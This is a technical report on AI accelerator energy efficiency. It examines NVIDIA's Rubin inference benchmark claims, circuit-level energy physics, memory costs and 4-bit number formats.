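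The benchmark, AgentX, imitates a coding agent, a model that writes software over many steps and calls on other programs. Quilici and colleagues built its first version from 393 recorded sessions in which SemiAnalysis staff used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. AgentX replaces the private text with synthetic text but keeps the length of each request, the pauses between requests and the pattern of repeated material. In the DeepSeek V4 Pro runs, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. These long inputs make memory much more important than in CoreWeave's test.

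AgentX is part of InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public benchmark suite. According to SemiAnalysis's *About InferenceX*, each result on its dashboard comes from a public script and links to the full log, so anyone with the same hardware can repeat the test. NVIDIA is an entrant and also maintains the program that replays the sessions, but the public scripts and logs would make a manipulated result easier to catch. Outsiders could not check NVIDIA's thirtyfold figure this way when the company announced it.

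A later result is easier to examine because NVIDIA published the numbers behind it. The result comes from MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons that measures how well systems serve agents. NVIDIA (2026) reported that Rubin achieved more than ten times the GB300's throughput per kilowatt on Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, when each user received at least 50 tokens per second, counting the wait for the first token. MLCommons had verified the GB300 result, but Rubin's was still provisional.

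| | GB300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 48 | 32 |
| Requests handled at once | 48 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per second, whole system | 2,210 | 41,414 |
| Tokens per second per GPU | 46 | 1,294 |
| Power counted (kilowatts) | 60 | 100.9 |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 37 | 410 |

Rubin handled 32 requests per GPU, while the GB300 handled one. This explains most of the difference in output, since a GPU working on 32 requests at once can use each read of the weights for all of them. Rubin was also slower to start answering. One request in ten took more than 4.7 seconds to produce its first token, compared with 2.3 seconds on the GB300. Quilici and colleagues consider anything up to about 5 seconds normal for agents, so Rubin was close to the limit.

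The power figures are what NVIDIA calls provisioned power, which is an allowance rather than measured use. Rubin's 100.9 kilowatts is exactly 32/72 of the 227 kilowatts at which NVIDIA rates a whole rack. The GB300's 60 kilowatts is only 1.25 kilowatts per GPU, less than the 1.4 kilowatts assumed earlier for the chip alone. If the GB300 figure is too low, correcting it would increase Rubin's advantage. The result therefore does not seem to depend on a favourable power figure for Rubin, though it depends heavily on the chosen speed.

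NVIDIA's summary of its MLPerf results gives gains of 5 to 10 times per kilowatt across Kimi K3 and two smaller models. The thirtyfold figure is therefore best read as the largest gain anyone has reported for one model at one speed. For a data centre serving a mixture of users, a gain of 2 to 10 times over Blackwell is better supported, nearer 2 for slow, high-volume work and nearer 10 for fast responses and long inputs.

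### How a twofold gain becomes tenfold

Most of the extra gain comes from a fixed delay in every decoding step. A system must read the weights and pass messages between its chips before it can produce another token for any user. Only the remaining time is available for serving additional users.

An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose each step takes an older system 8 milliseconds for the fixed work plus 0.1 milliseconds per user. A newer system does everything 2.4 times as fast and draws 1.7 times the power, figures loosely based on the change from the GB200 to Rubin.

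| Time allowed per token | Tokens per second per user | Users on older system | Users on newer system | Gain in output per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 ms | 25 | 320 | 880 | 1.6 times |
| 10 ms | 100 | 20 | 160 | 4.7 times |
| 9 ms | 111 | 10 | 136 | 8 times |
| 8 ms | 125 | 0 | 112 | Unlimited |

The hardware is the same in every row. At 40 milliseconds per token, the fixed work takes a fifth of the older system's time, and the newer system's advantage is close to what you would expect from its specifications. At 9 milliseconds, the fixed work leaves the older system almost no time to serve users, so the ratio becomes very large. At 8 milliseconds, the older system can't serve any users. A company can therefore get nearly any ratio it wants by choosing a speed close to the older system's limit.

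A customer who needs 150 tokens per second does get far more work from each megawatt with the newer system. But an operator who can accept slower responses could get much more work from the older system than the headline ratio implies.

Memory capacity matters as well as speed, especially for agents. A system with room to keep the KV cache for a long conversation can reuse those results at the next step. Otherwise, it has to fetch them from slower memory or calculate them again. Quilici and colleagues compared the B200 with the B300, a version with 50% more memory. When running DeepSeek V4 Pro, the B300 system had room in its fast memory for the results of about 43 million tokens, nearly twice the B200's 22 million, because the model's weights take up the same amount of memory on both. With 384 sessions running, the B300 had 91% of the earlier results it needed in fast memory, compared with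 73% for the B200 running about half as many sessions.

Linking more chips together also raises the output of each chip. If 72 GPUs share a model, each holds only a few of its experts and receives the tokens for those experts from the users of all 72, so it can do more arithmetic each time it reads a weight. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026), by the venture capital firm Wing, cites a SemiAnalysis measurement in which a B200 chip running DeepSeek R1 produced 941 tokens per second in a server with eight GPUs and 4,130 in a rack with 72. That is a 4.4-fold increase with no change in the chip's peak FLOP per joule.

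Rubin and Blackwell racks both link 72 GPUs, so the number of linked chips does not explain the difference between them, although Rubin's links are faster. The number does help explain the even larger ratios between Blackwell and the previous generation, Hopper. NVIDIA compared the GB300, a Blackwell rack, with a server of eight H200s, which are Hopper H100s with more memory. It reported up to 15 times the throughput per megawatt on DeepSeek V4 Pro and about 80 times on Kimi K3. On peak arithmetic, the ratio is only about 3.8, even when the GB300's 4-bit rate is compared with the H100's 8-bit rate.

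Kimi K3 is particularly hard to run on older servers. According to Quilici and colleagues, it is too big to fit even on an eight-GPU B200 server, so operators have to spread it over several machines with slower connections. They also say engineers have put little effort into tuning software to run it on Hopper chips, so some of the eightyfold ratio reflects this lack of tuning. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, independently supports a large improvement, though not that specific number. It counted how many coding agents a system could serve per megawatt and found a big gain from Hopper to Blackwell, with further advantages for whole racks.

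Software can change a chip's output as much as several generations of new hardware can. Wing reports that AMD's MI355X produced 192 tokens per second per GPU on the model Qwen3.5 in February 2026 and 3,660 in May, after programmers made three changes to the open-source software that ran it. The nineteenfold gain mostly means that the February software was very poor. Good software can also let a chip produce more tokens each time it reads the model's weights. In speculative decoding, for example, the system guesses several tokens with little computation, then checks them all in a single reading of the weights.

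Sending work to the wrong chip can waste much of the saving from reusing earlier results. In one test by Quilici and colleagues, a GB200 system running the model MiniMax M3 could have reused earlier results for 96% of its input but did so for only 28.8%. Each chip kept its own part of the cache, so when a long conversation returned to the wrong chip, that chip had to process the whole text again. A measure of utilisation would count the FLOP in these repeated calculations, although they added nothing to the output.

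Tokens per megawatt is therefore a poor substitute for FLOP per joule in a forecast of total computation. It better measures what a company serving a given model can do with a fixed power supply. But much of a new system's lead in tokens per megawatt may come from improvements that operators can later apply to the old system, or that they can make only once.

### Growth across all AI chips

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which rates chips on memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Epoch AI built the index because inference performance can improve much more than raw computing speed suggests (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

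Li then combined the index with data on chip sales. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, published in November 2026, he found that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Both figures include the effect of companies buying more chips, so neither measures efficiency.

Dividing one figure by the other removes that effect. If both describe the same chips, their power draw cancels out, and agentic capacity per watt must have grown 1.8 times as much as 8-bit FLOP per watt. This ratio is far below the tenfold and thirtyfold claims for single racks, but it is a better guide to industry-wide growth because it does not depend on choosing a speed at which one system fails. It covers only one year, and capacity can keep growing faster than FLOP/s only while memory and links improve faster than arithmetic.

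Even this growth may not keep up with demand. Sevilla (2026) estimated in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply them.

### Training

Training benefits much less from these changes, because it already reuses each weight many times. In the MLPerf Training results of November 2026, NVIDIA (2026) reported that Rubin was up to twice as fast as Blackwell Ultra, the chip in the GB300. The benchmark measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set accuracy. MLCommons has a separate procedure for measuring energy, MLPerf Power, but it is optional.

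Rated power roughly indicates the change in efficiency. Rubin is rated at 2,300 watts and the GB300 at about 1,400, a ratio of 1.6. If NVIDIA compared equal numbers of GPUs at full power, doubling the speed would mean about 1.2 times as much training per joule. If it ran Rubin at the 1,800-watt setting, it would be nearly 1.6 times as much. Since "up to" refers to the best result among several models, the typical gain is probably lower.

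From the GB300 to Rubin, delivered performance grew more slowly than peak performance. The peak rate rose 2.3-fold at 4 bits and 3.5-fold at 8 bits, but training speed no more than doubled. Some parts of training use longer numbers, for which Rubin improved less, and chips also spend time exchanging results. Rubin's software is also new, and training will probably get faster as engineers tune it, as happened with the GB200.

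*NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) presents the twofold gain in training speed alongside the tenfold gain in agentic throughput per watt. Only the second is a measure of performance relative to power. The estimate of 1.2 to 1.6 is the relevant one for judging how much larger a training run could become under a fixed power supply, and the tenfold figure is almost irrelevant to that question.

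### Power used outside the chips

Epoch AI estimates a site's peak power demand by multiplying the accelerators' demand by 2.5, which implies that accelerators account for 40% of the total. Most of the rest goes to general-purpose processors, networking and cooling, and some is lost as heat during voltage conversion.

GPUs seem to account for a larger share of power in recent racks. SemiAnalysis assigns 1.87 kilowatts to each GB200 GPU, including its portion of the other equipment and cooling, and the GPU's rated 1,200 watts is 64% of that. Rubin GPUs account for about 73% of their rack's rated power, which excludes any cooling plant. The 40% figure may cover more of the site, such as storage and spare capacity, so overhead may not have fallen by as much as the difference between these figures.

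If accelerators draw 40% of the power, giving them all of it would raise output 2.5-fold, or 1.6-fold if they already draw 64%. No operator could achieve this, because accelerators need processors to feed them and networks to connect them. Cooling and conversion losses are the main overheads an operator can cut without harming performance. If these add 20% to the power of the computing equipment, halving them would allow 9% more computation, which is less than the chips have recently gained in a single year.

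Rubin may make some of that saving easier. Ibarra and colleagues note that it can run with coolant at 45°C, warm enough for a specially designed data centre to do without chillers. They still assumed the same cooling overhead when comparing Rubin with Blackwell, because most operators build data centres to hold many types of equipment.

### Limiting the power of each chip

An operator can also get more computation from a site by installing more chips and running each below its maximum power, because each operation takes less energy at a lower clock speed. Each chip should lose the least output during decode, when its arithmetic circuits already spend much of their time waiting for memory, and more during prefill and training.

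Rubin's two power settings show roughly how large the gain could be. Chu and colleagues estimate that a rack draws 20% more power at the higher setting, so a site could run 20% more racks on the same power at the lower one. If the higher setting adds 10% to each rack's performance, choosing the lower one raises the site's total output by 9%. If it adds only 5%, the total rises by 14%. These figures are calculations from an analyst's estimate, not measurements, and the operator would have to pay for the extra racks.

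NVIDIA's MaxLPS system uses a different kind of spare capacity, the power left unused because chips rarely all reach their limits at once. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) repeats the company's figure of up to 40% more GPUs for the same power.

For those extra GPUs to raise output by the full 40%, the average chip must need no more than about 71% of the power previously reserved for it. That is plausible for a site serving many separate users, whose demand peaks at different times. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step and reach peak power together, so the system would have to slow them down more often. Even the full 40% would be a one-time gain, equal to only about 16 months of improvement at the 28% annual rate of recent chips.

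## Where the energy goes inside an accelerator

At its 16-bit peak and full rated power, an H100 uses about 0.71 picojoules per operation (a picojoule, or pJ, is 10⁻¹² joules). When the chip multiplies large matrices, most of the energy goes into the arithmetic circuits. When it generates text for a single user, nearly all of the energy goes into fetching numbers from memory. The benefit of improving any one part of the chip therefore depends on the workload.

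### How a gate loses energy

Nearly all digital chips use CMOS, in which transistors work in complementary pairs. One transistor connects a gate's output to the power supply to output a 1, and the other connects it to ground to output a 0. The output wire and the transistors it drives have a capacitance C, so raising them to voltage V takes a charge of CV.

The loss follows in three steps:

1. The supply delivers the charge CV at voltage V, which takes energy CV².
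2. The output's voltage climbs from 0 to V as it fills, averaging V/2, so the output stores only ½CV². The other half turns to heat in the transistor that carried the current.
3. When the output returns to 0, the stored ½CV² flows to ground and also turns to heat.

Each cycle of charging and discharging therefore loses CV². A transistor with lower resistance completes the cycle faster but loses the same energy.

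Most gates do not switch in every clock cycle. If α is the average fraction of clock cycles in which a gate charges and discharges, C is now the capacitance of the whole chip and f is the clock frequency, then

dynamic power = α × C × V² × f

Gonzalez, Gordon and Horowitz (1997), in *Supply and Threshold Voltage Scaling for Low Power CMOS*, use switching power, αCV²f, as the main term in their model. If a circuit completes one operation per clock cycle, dividing by the clock frequency f gives an energy of αCV² per operation. This energy doesn't depend on frequency, so slowing the clock without lowering the voltage reduces a chip's power but not the switching energy of each operation.

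Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* that a modern transistor has a gate capacitance of about 64 × 10⁻¹⁸ farads and uses 30 to 50 attojoules (10⁻¹⁸ joules) each time it switches. The lower energy implies a supply of about 0.7 volts. According to the paper, even the most efficient digital circuit needs about 0.1 picojoules (100,000 attojoules) to multiply two 8-bit numbers and add the result to a total, as much energy as switching a transistor 2,000 to 3,300 times.

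Wires add a great deal to this. Ho and colleagues put the capacitance of on-chip wiring at about 2 picofarads per centimetre, so a wire a third of a micrometre long has as much capacitance as the transistor gate above. At 0.7 volts, changing the value on a one-centimetre wire loses about 0.5 pJ, five times the energy of that whole 8-bit calculation.

### Leakage and the stalled supply voltage

Transistors also leak current when they are off, so a chip loses energy even when it is idle. Ho and colleagues multiply a typical leakage current of 10 nanoamps by 0.65 volts and by the H100's 80 billion transistors, which gives 520 watts. Real chips must leak far less, because an H100 at its 16-bit peak needs most of its 700 watts for arithmetic. Ho and colleagues also cite work from 2013 and 2014 in which switching still accounted for most of the energy use, and one estimate put leakage below 2%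 of a processor's energy. Designers limit leakage by giving some transistors a higher threshold voltage, which makes them slower, and by cutting the power to idle blocks.

Some leakage is worth accepting, because lowering the threshold voltage increases leakage but lets a circuit reach the same speed at a lower supply voltage, which saves switching energy. In *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, Horowitz, Alon and colleagues report that total energy is lowest when leakage is about 30% of active power. Total energy changes by less than 10% as leakage ranges from 20% to 100% of active power.

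This tradeoff has kept the supply voltage from falling much since Dennard scaling ended, because lowering it further would either reduce speed or greatly increase leakage. Mamaluy and colleagues say voltage scaling has effectively ceased, so new manufacturing processes now save switching energy mainly by reducing capacitance.

Manufacturing variation also keeps the voltage up. Gonzalez and colleagues' simplest model gave an ideal supply of only 250 millivolts for 1997 technology. But threshold voltages vary with temperature and from transistor to transistor, and a manufacturer has to guarantee that the slowest chips are fast enough and the leakiest ones don't overheat. Allowing for this variation made the product of energy and delay about four times worse at that ideal point, so the practical optimum was a higher voltage.

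Lowering the voltage saves energy only down to a point, even when speed does not matter. In *Theoretical and Practical Limits of Dynamic Voltage Scaling*, Zhai, Blaauw and colleagues simulated a chain of 50 simple gates that still worked at 48 millivolts but used the least energy per operation at about 200 millivolts. Below that, the gates became so slow that the extra leakage during each operation outweighed the saving in switching energy. In circuits where most gates are idle at any moment, energy per operation is lowest at a higher voltage.

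### Running more chips more slowly

Today's accelerators run well above their minimum-energy voltage because speed is valuable. An operator short of power can reverse that choice. Suppose voltage and clock frequency both fall by 15%, and ignore leakage and memory:

- Energy per operation falls to 0.85², or 72% of its old value, so each joule yields 38% more operations.
- Power per chip falls to 0.85³, or 61%, so the same supply can run 63% more chips.
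- Each chip does 15% less work, so the capital cost of each unit of computing capacity rises by 18%.

The site therefore gets 38% more computation by buying 63% more chips. A more optimistic slide in Hot Chips' *Facing the Hot Chip Challenge (Again)* claims that cutting voltage and frequency by 15% and doubling the chip area gives about 1.8 times the performance at the same power. By the formula above, these changes would give 1.7 times the performance and use 23% more power.

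Slowing chips further to save energy becomes expensive. In simulations by Gonzalez and colleagues, halving the speed of the gates cut energy per operation by a factor of 1.7. At fixed total power, getting 1.7 times the computation this way would require buying 3.4 times as many chips. The simulated circuits also started from a much higher voltage than modern chips use, so a modern chip has less to gain.

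Memory and leakage power also limit the gain from slowing the clock, because neither falls in proportion to clock speed. Froening (2026) found that the energy an NVIDIA A30 used for one layer of a language model followed a U-shaped curve as the clock speed changed. When the clock was too slow, the calculation took longer, so the chip's constant power draw used more energy.

### Energy per event

In 2014, Mark Horowitz of Stanford University published a widely cited list of the energy used by basic operations on a 45-nanometre chip. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) repeats the main figures: 0.4 to 3.7 picojoules (pJ) for a floating-point operation, 10 to 100 pJ for reading a cache (memory on the processor chip), and 1,300 to 2,600 pJ for reading 64 bits from memory on another chip.

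The table lists these alongside newer figures. The figures for NVIDIA's A100, a 7-nanometre GPU from 2020, come from *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026), an energy model built on published measurements of individual components. Those for the H100 come from *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026). *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues, 2026) measured the power used by the H200's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the processor. The table's HBM figure is that power divided by the chip's read rate during the measurement.

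| Event | Horowitz, 45 nm (pJ) | Newer figure (pJ) | Basis of newer figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit multiplication | 3.7 | 1.3 | 7 nm circuit, *Data Gravity* |
| 16-bit operation | 0.4 (addition) | 0.70; 0.52 | Matrix units of the A100; H100 |
| 8-bit multiply and add | 0.03 (addition alone) | 0.1 or more | Mamaluy and colleagues |
| Reading one bit from on-chip memory | 0.16–1.6 | 1.6; 4.7 | A100's small local memory; its large shared cache |
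| Moving one bit across a chip | not listed | 0.6 | Ho and colleagues |
| Moving one bit off a chip | not listed | 1–10; 8 | General range, Ho and colleagues; link between A100s |
| Reading one bit from main memory | 20–41 | 13.1; 11.7; 6.9 | A100; H100; H200, memory alone |

Figures in the same row are not always comparable, because Horowitz listed bare circuits, while the A100 and H100 figures come from working chips and include some of the energy for control, registers and wiring. This is why the energy used by a 16-bit operation appears to have risen. For the 32-bit multiplication, where both figures describe a circuit, energy fell by a factor of 2.8.

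The memory figures also differ in what they include. Karfakis and colleagues divide the A100's 13.1 pJ per bit into 4.6 for the memory and its link and 8.5 for overhead on the GPU. The H200's 6.9 pJ per bit covers only what the GPU reports as memory power, so the drop from 13.1 to 6.9 does not show that memory became almost twice as efficient.

These figures give a rough power budget for the H100. Performing 989 trillion operations a second at 0.52 pJ each uses 514 watts, or 73% of the chip's 700-watt rating. Reading memory at the full 3.35 terabytes per second takes another 313 watts. The total of 827 watts exceeds the rating, so the chip probably could not sustain both peak rates at once. If everything except arithmetic used no energy, the chip's 16-bit efficiency would rise only from 1.4 to 1.9 × 10¹² FLOP per joule.

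### One user and four hundred

An example shows how much depends on reuse. An 8,192 by 8,192 matrix has about 67 million weights. At 16 bits each, they take up 134 megabytes, too much for the H100's on-chip cache, so the chip has to read them from main memory.

Applying the matrix to one user's token takes one multiplication and one addition per weight. At 0.52 pJ each, these operations use 1.04 pJ per weight. Reading the weight's 16 bits at 11.68 pJ per bit uses 187 pJ, which is 180 times as much. If several users' tokens go through the matrix together, the chip repeats the arithmetic for each user but reads the weights only once.

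| Users served together | Arithmetic (millijoules) | Reading weights (millijoules) | Arithmetic's share | Energy per user (millijoules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 12.5 | 0.6% | 12.6 |
| 32 | 2.2 | 12.5 | 15% | 0.46 |
| 180 | 12.6 | 12.5 | 50% | 0.14 |
| 400 | 27.9 | 12.5 | 69% | 0.10 |

Energy per user falls about 125-fold between the first row and the last on the same hardware. These totals leave out leakage and the users' own input and output numbers, which are small compared with the weights.

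The rows of the table differ in arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte read from memory. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, and each user needs two operations with it, so the number of operations per byte equals the number of users.

Operations per byte also determines speed. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, set out the standard rule, known as the roofline model:

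maximum speed = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and move up to 3.35 trillion bytes per second to and from memory, a ratio of about 295 operations per byte. Memory bandwidth limits workloads that do fewer operations per byte than this, and arithmetic speed limits the rest.

### When faster arithmetic stops helping

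An H100 takes 40 microseconds to read the example matrix. For one user, the arithmetic takes 0.14 microseconds and can overlap with the reading, so doubling the arithmetic speed would save no time. For 400 users, the arithmetic takes 54 microseconds. Doubling its speed would cut that to 27, but reading the matrix would still take 40, so the step would run only 1.36 times as fast.

Halving the energy of each arithmetic operation saves 0.3% of the total energy with one user and 34% with 400. Arithmetic accounts for half the energy at 180 users, but memory limits speed until there are 295, so more efficient arithmetic starts to matter at fewer users than faster arithmetic does.

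Serving more users does not reduce the energy per token of every memory read, because each user has a separate KV cache that other users' tokens cannot share. Patel and Singh calculate that the cache for Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, takes up 1.3 gigabytes after about 4,000 tokens. At the H100's 11.68 pJ per bit, reading it takes about 0.12 joules per token, more than the 0.07 joules for multiplying by all the model's weights. At 128,000 tokens the cache is 43 gigabytes, and reading it takes 4 joules per token. Newer designs reduce the size of the cache. Patel and Singh report that the compressed cache in DeepSeek's models is roughly a tenth of the usual size.

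Faster arithmetic can still save energy indirectly if an operator changes how the system runs. Karfakis and colleagues modelled 144 A100s generating text with DeepSeek-V3, with each user receiving at least 15 tokens a second. When they doubled one resource at a time and changed nothing else, no upgrade saved more than 6% of the energy per token. When they also allowed the batch size and the division of work between chips to change, doubling the arithmetic speed saved 31% and doubling memory bandwidth saved 26%. Faster chips could serve more users at once while maintaining the minimum speed, which spread each memory read over more tokens.

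For training, doubling the memory capacity saved the most energy, 28%, largely because the chips had room to store intermediate results instead of recalculating them. These results are simulated, but the same model predicted the measured energy of real A100 runs to within about 3% to 7% on average.

### What engineers can still improve

An ordinary processor spends far more energy fetching instructions and moving numbers in and out of registers than on the arithmetic. A matrix unit spreads that overhead over many operations. *Architectures for the AI Era* (Jouppi, 2025) describes the version in Google's TPUs, a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbours. The grid uses each fetched number more than 100 times and cuts the overhead energy per operation more than tenfold. On the A100, a 16-bit operation takes 13 pJ in the ordinary circuits and 0.70 pJ in the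 matrix units.

Current chips already achieve most of this saving, though some designs reuse data more than others. *TPU v4* (2023) reports that Google's chip uses each input 128 times within its matrix unit, compared with 4 times on the A100, and suggests this as one reason the A100 drew more power. Larger units waste energy when there is too little work to fill them. Karfakis and colleagues found that an A100 generating text for a few users performed up to 64 times as many matrix operations as it needed, most of them on zeros added as padding. This padding accounted for up to a fifth of the switching energy.

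A wire's capacitance per centimetre hardly changes as chips shrink, so designers save energy mainly by moving data shorter distances. More on-chip memory helps them do this, and increasing it from 32 to 160 megabytes on TPU v4 raised performance per watt by 24%. But on-chip memory cells are shrinking slowly. *Ten Lessons from Three Generations of Google TPUs* (McLellan, 2021), a summary of a paper by Google engineers, reports that 7-nanometre chips held about a fifth as much memory per square millimetre as ideal scaling from 65 nanometres would have given.

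**Stacked memory.** The energy efficiency of main memory has improved more than that of any part of the chip. McLellan reports that its access energy fell 6.3-fold between the 45- and 7-nanometre generations, because manufacturers began stacking memory chips and placing them beside the processor. Over the same period, wires improved less than twofold and on-chip memory improved 1.3- to 2.4-fold.

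The latest improvement looks much smaller. Olgun and colleagues estimate that HBM4, the newest generation of stacked memory, will use 0% to 6% less energy per bit than HBM3E when both run at the top speeds they modelled. If bandwidth grows faster than energy per bit falls, memory takes a larger share of the power. They measured the H200's memory using 248 watts at nearly full bandwidth, which is 35% of the chip's power rating. At their highest HBM4 estimate of 6.7 pJ per bit, moving 19.2 terabytes per second in Rubin would take about 1,030 watts, or 45% of its rating. That may be too high, because the estimate uses electrical currents from HBM3E, and newer manufacturing could reduce them.

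Stacking memory directly on top of the processor would shorten the path further. Karfakis and colleagues simulated such a chip with the A100's arithmetic circuits, limiting it to 250 watts because the stack traps heat. It generated text 1.85 times as fast as a 400-watt A100 and trained models 1.17 times as fast. Per watt of rated power, it was about three times as fast at generating text and nearly twice as fast at training.

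But memory that uses less energy per bit does not always produce more tokens per joule. In another simulation, Karfakis and colleagues compared HBM with GDDR7, a cheaper memory that uses 1.4 times the energy per bit but allowed over three times the capacity. For users who could accept fewer than 20 tokens a second, GDDR7 produced up to 2.3 times as many tokens per joule, because the extra capacity let the system serve more users at once.

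**Optical links.** Electrical signals weaken along a copper wire, especially at high data rates, and the circuits that compensate use more energy as the distance grows. Light in a fibre loses very little over the length of a data centre. Replacing copper with fibre saves energy only on traffic between chips. A GB200 GPU can send 900 gigabytes a second to its neighbours, which at 8 pJ per bit would take 58 watts, about 5% of the chip's rated power. Optics can save more on the longer links between racks, where operators already use them. NVIDIA says that building the optical parts into the switch, instead of plugging them in as separate modules, makes its network switches 3.5 times as power-efficient.

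**New transistors and backside power.** In the newest manufacturing processes, the gate surrounds the transistor's channel, which controls leakage better. The next change is to deliver power from the back of the chip. Power and signal wires currently share the limited space above the transistors, and the supply loses some voltage in the thin wires. Thicker wires on the back reduce that loss, so the chip can run from a lower supply voltage. A cut from 0.75 to 0.70 volts, for example, would reduce switching energy by 13%.

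TSMC, which manufactures NVIDIA's GPUs, says its N2 process, the first it has built with these surrounding gates, uses 25% to 30% less power than its N3E process at the same speed. It promises that A16, which adds backside power, will use 15% to 20% less than an improved version of N2. N2's cut of 25% to 30% means 1.33 to 1.43 times as many operations per joule. With two to three years between major processes, efficiency would grow by roughly 10% to 20% a year.

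This is faster than the 9% a year implied by McLellan's longer record, an average energy gain of 2.6-fold from 45 to 7 nanometres over about eleven years. Both rates are below the 28% a year by which peak 8-bit efficiency rose from the H100 to Rubin, so designers have to get the rest from the chip's layout. TSMC's figures also describe logic, not main memory. In the worked example, cutting the energy used for arithmetic by 25% to 30% would save 17% to 21% of the total energy with 400 users, but only about 0.2% with one.

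## How much low-precision arithmetic has supplied and can still supply

Shorter numbers account for more than half of the gain in peak efficiency from 16-bit arithmetic on an H100 to 4-bit arithmetic on Rubin. Developers benefit from this only if models still work well at 4 bits. Researchers have trained large models mostly in 4-bit arithmetic with little loss of quality. Formats shorter than 4 bits have had much less testing, and there are few bits left to remove.

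### How 4-bit numbers work

A floating-point number equals ±(1 + fraction) × 2^exponent. BF16, a common 16-bit format for training, has 8 exponent bits and 7 fraction bits. The 4-bit format, called E2M1, has 2 exponent bits and 1 fraction bit. The fraction bit sets (1 + fraction) to 1 or 1.5, and three of the four exponent patterns multiply that by 1, 2 or 4, which gives magnitudes of 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The fourth pattern covers 0 and 0.5.

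The largest 4-bit value in the MXFP4 format is only 12 times the smallest non-zero one (*Training LLMs with MXFP4*, 2025). The numbers inside a model vary far more than that, so each block of 4-bit numbers needs a shared scale. *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning* (2023) defines each number's value as its stored element multiplied by the block's scale, so an element of 3 in a block with a scale of 0.5 represents 1.5.

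MXFP4, an open standard, groups numbers into blocks of 32 that share an 8-bit scale, which must be a power of two. NVFP4 uses blocks of 16, and its 8-bit scales can also take values between powers of two. It adds one 32-bit scale for each whole array. *MXCode* (2026) gives the storage per number as the bits per element plus the bits per scale divided by the block size. That comes to 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits for MXFP4 and 4 + 8/16 = 4.5 bits for NVFP4.

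Suppose a block contains 6.8, −3.2, 2.2, 1.1 and 0.2 (a real block would be longer). For MXFP4, *Cruella* (2026) sets out a rule that subtracts 2 from the exponent of the largest number to get the exponent of the scale. Since 6.8 lies between 2² and 2³, its exponent is 2, and the scale is 2⁰, or 1. For NVFP4, the scale should map the largest number to 6, the top of the 4-bit range. Dividing 6.8 by 6 gives 1.133, and the nearest available scale is 1.125.

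| Original | MXFP4 result (scale 1) | Original ÷ 1.125 | Nearest 4-bit value | NVFP4 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8 | 6 | 6.04 | 6 | 6.75 |
| −3.2 | −3 | −2.84 | −3 | −3.375 |
| 2.2 | 2 | 1.96 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 0.98 | 1 | 1.125 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |

MXFP4 misses the largest number by 12%, and NVFP4 misses it by less than 1%. Both lose the smallest one entirely.

NVFP4 has its own weakness, because its 4-bit numbers include no value between 4 and 6. If the block also contained 5.6, dividing by 1.125 would give 4.98, which rounds to 4 and decodes as 4.5, an error of 20%. *Four Over Six* (2025) proposes letting some blocks map their largest number to 4 instead of 6. In this example, the scale would become 1.75, and 5.6 would decode as 5.25.

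### Why fewer bits save energy

The size of a simple multiplier grows with the square of the bit width because it multiplies every bit of one number by every bit of the other. *Pareto-Optimal Quantized ResNet Is Mostly 4-bit* (2021) applies the same rule to the power an integer multiplier uses. Floating-point multiplication adds the exponents and multiplies only the fractions. With the leading 1 that the format doesn't store, a BF16 fraction has 8 bits and an E2M1 fraction has 2, so BF16 needs 8 × 8 = 64 one-bit products and E2M1 needs 2 × 2 = 4, a sixteenth as many.

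Lower precision saves less energy in memory and wires than in arithmetic. The energy for storing and moving data falls only in proportion to the number of bits, because each bit needs its own memory cell and must be sent separately. *CertiSum* (2026) reports a 3.8-fold saving from BF16 to MXFP4, slightly less than fourfold because MXFP4 also stores scale factors.

The circuit that adds each product to a running total also shrinks more slowly than the multiplier as precision falls. *Learning from Students* (2024) found that for E2M1, a 4-bit floating-point format, this accumulator is already 13.8% larger than the multiplier. Eliminating the multiplier's area entirely would therefore shrink the pair by only 47%. Floating-point addition needs a lot of circuitry because numbers with different exponents must be lined up first, as *INT v.s. FP* (2025) explains. Chips that reach 4 bits have therefore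 already gained most of the large savings available from smaller multipliers.

### Training in low precision

A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Training it takes three matrix multiplications per step, one in the forward pass, which makes predictions, and two in the backward pass, which calculates gradients (the direction and size of the change each weight needs). Researchers judge the result mainly by the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token.

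Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, gave an early account of how bits trade off against model size. They trained 465 language models at 3 to 16 bits, mostly with 30 to 220 million parameters and 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. They found that a model with N parameters trained at P bits performs like a smaller model at full precision:

effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

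Here γ is a fitted constant for how sensitive the model is to rounding. The cube appears because rounding affects the weights, the activations and the attention cache separately. If training compute is proportional to parameters × tokens × bits, training at 7 to 8 bits reaches a given loss with the least compute, however much is available. Below 4 bits, the model would have to be more than four times as large to compensate. In a floating-point test on models of up to about 1.6 billion parameters, the best precision was also near 7 to 8 bits.

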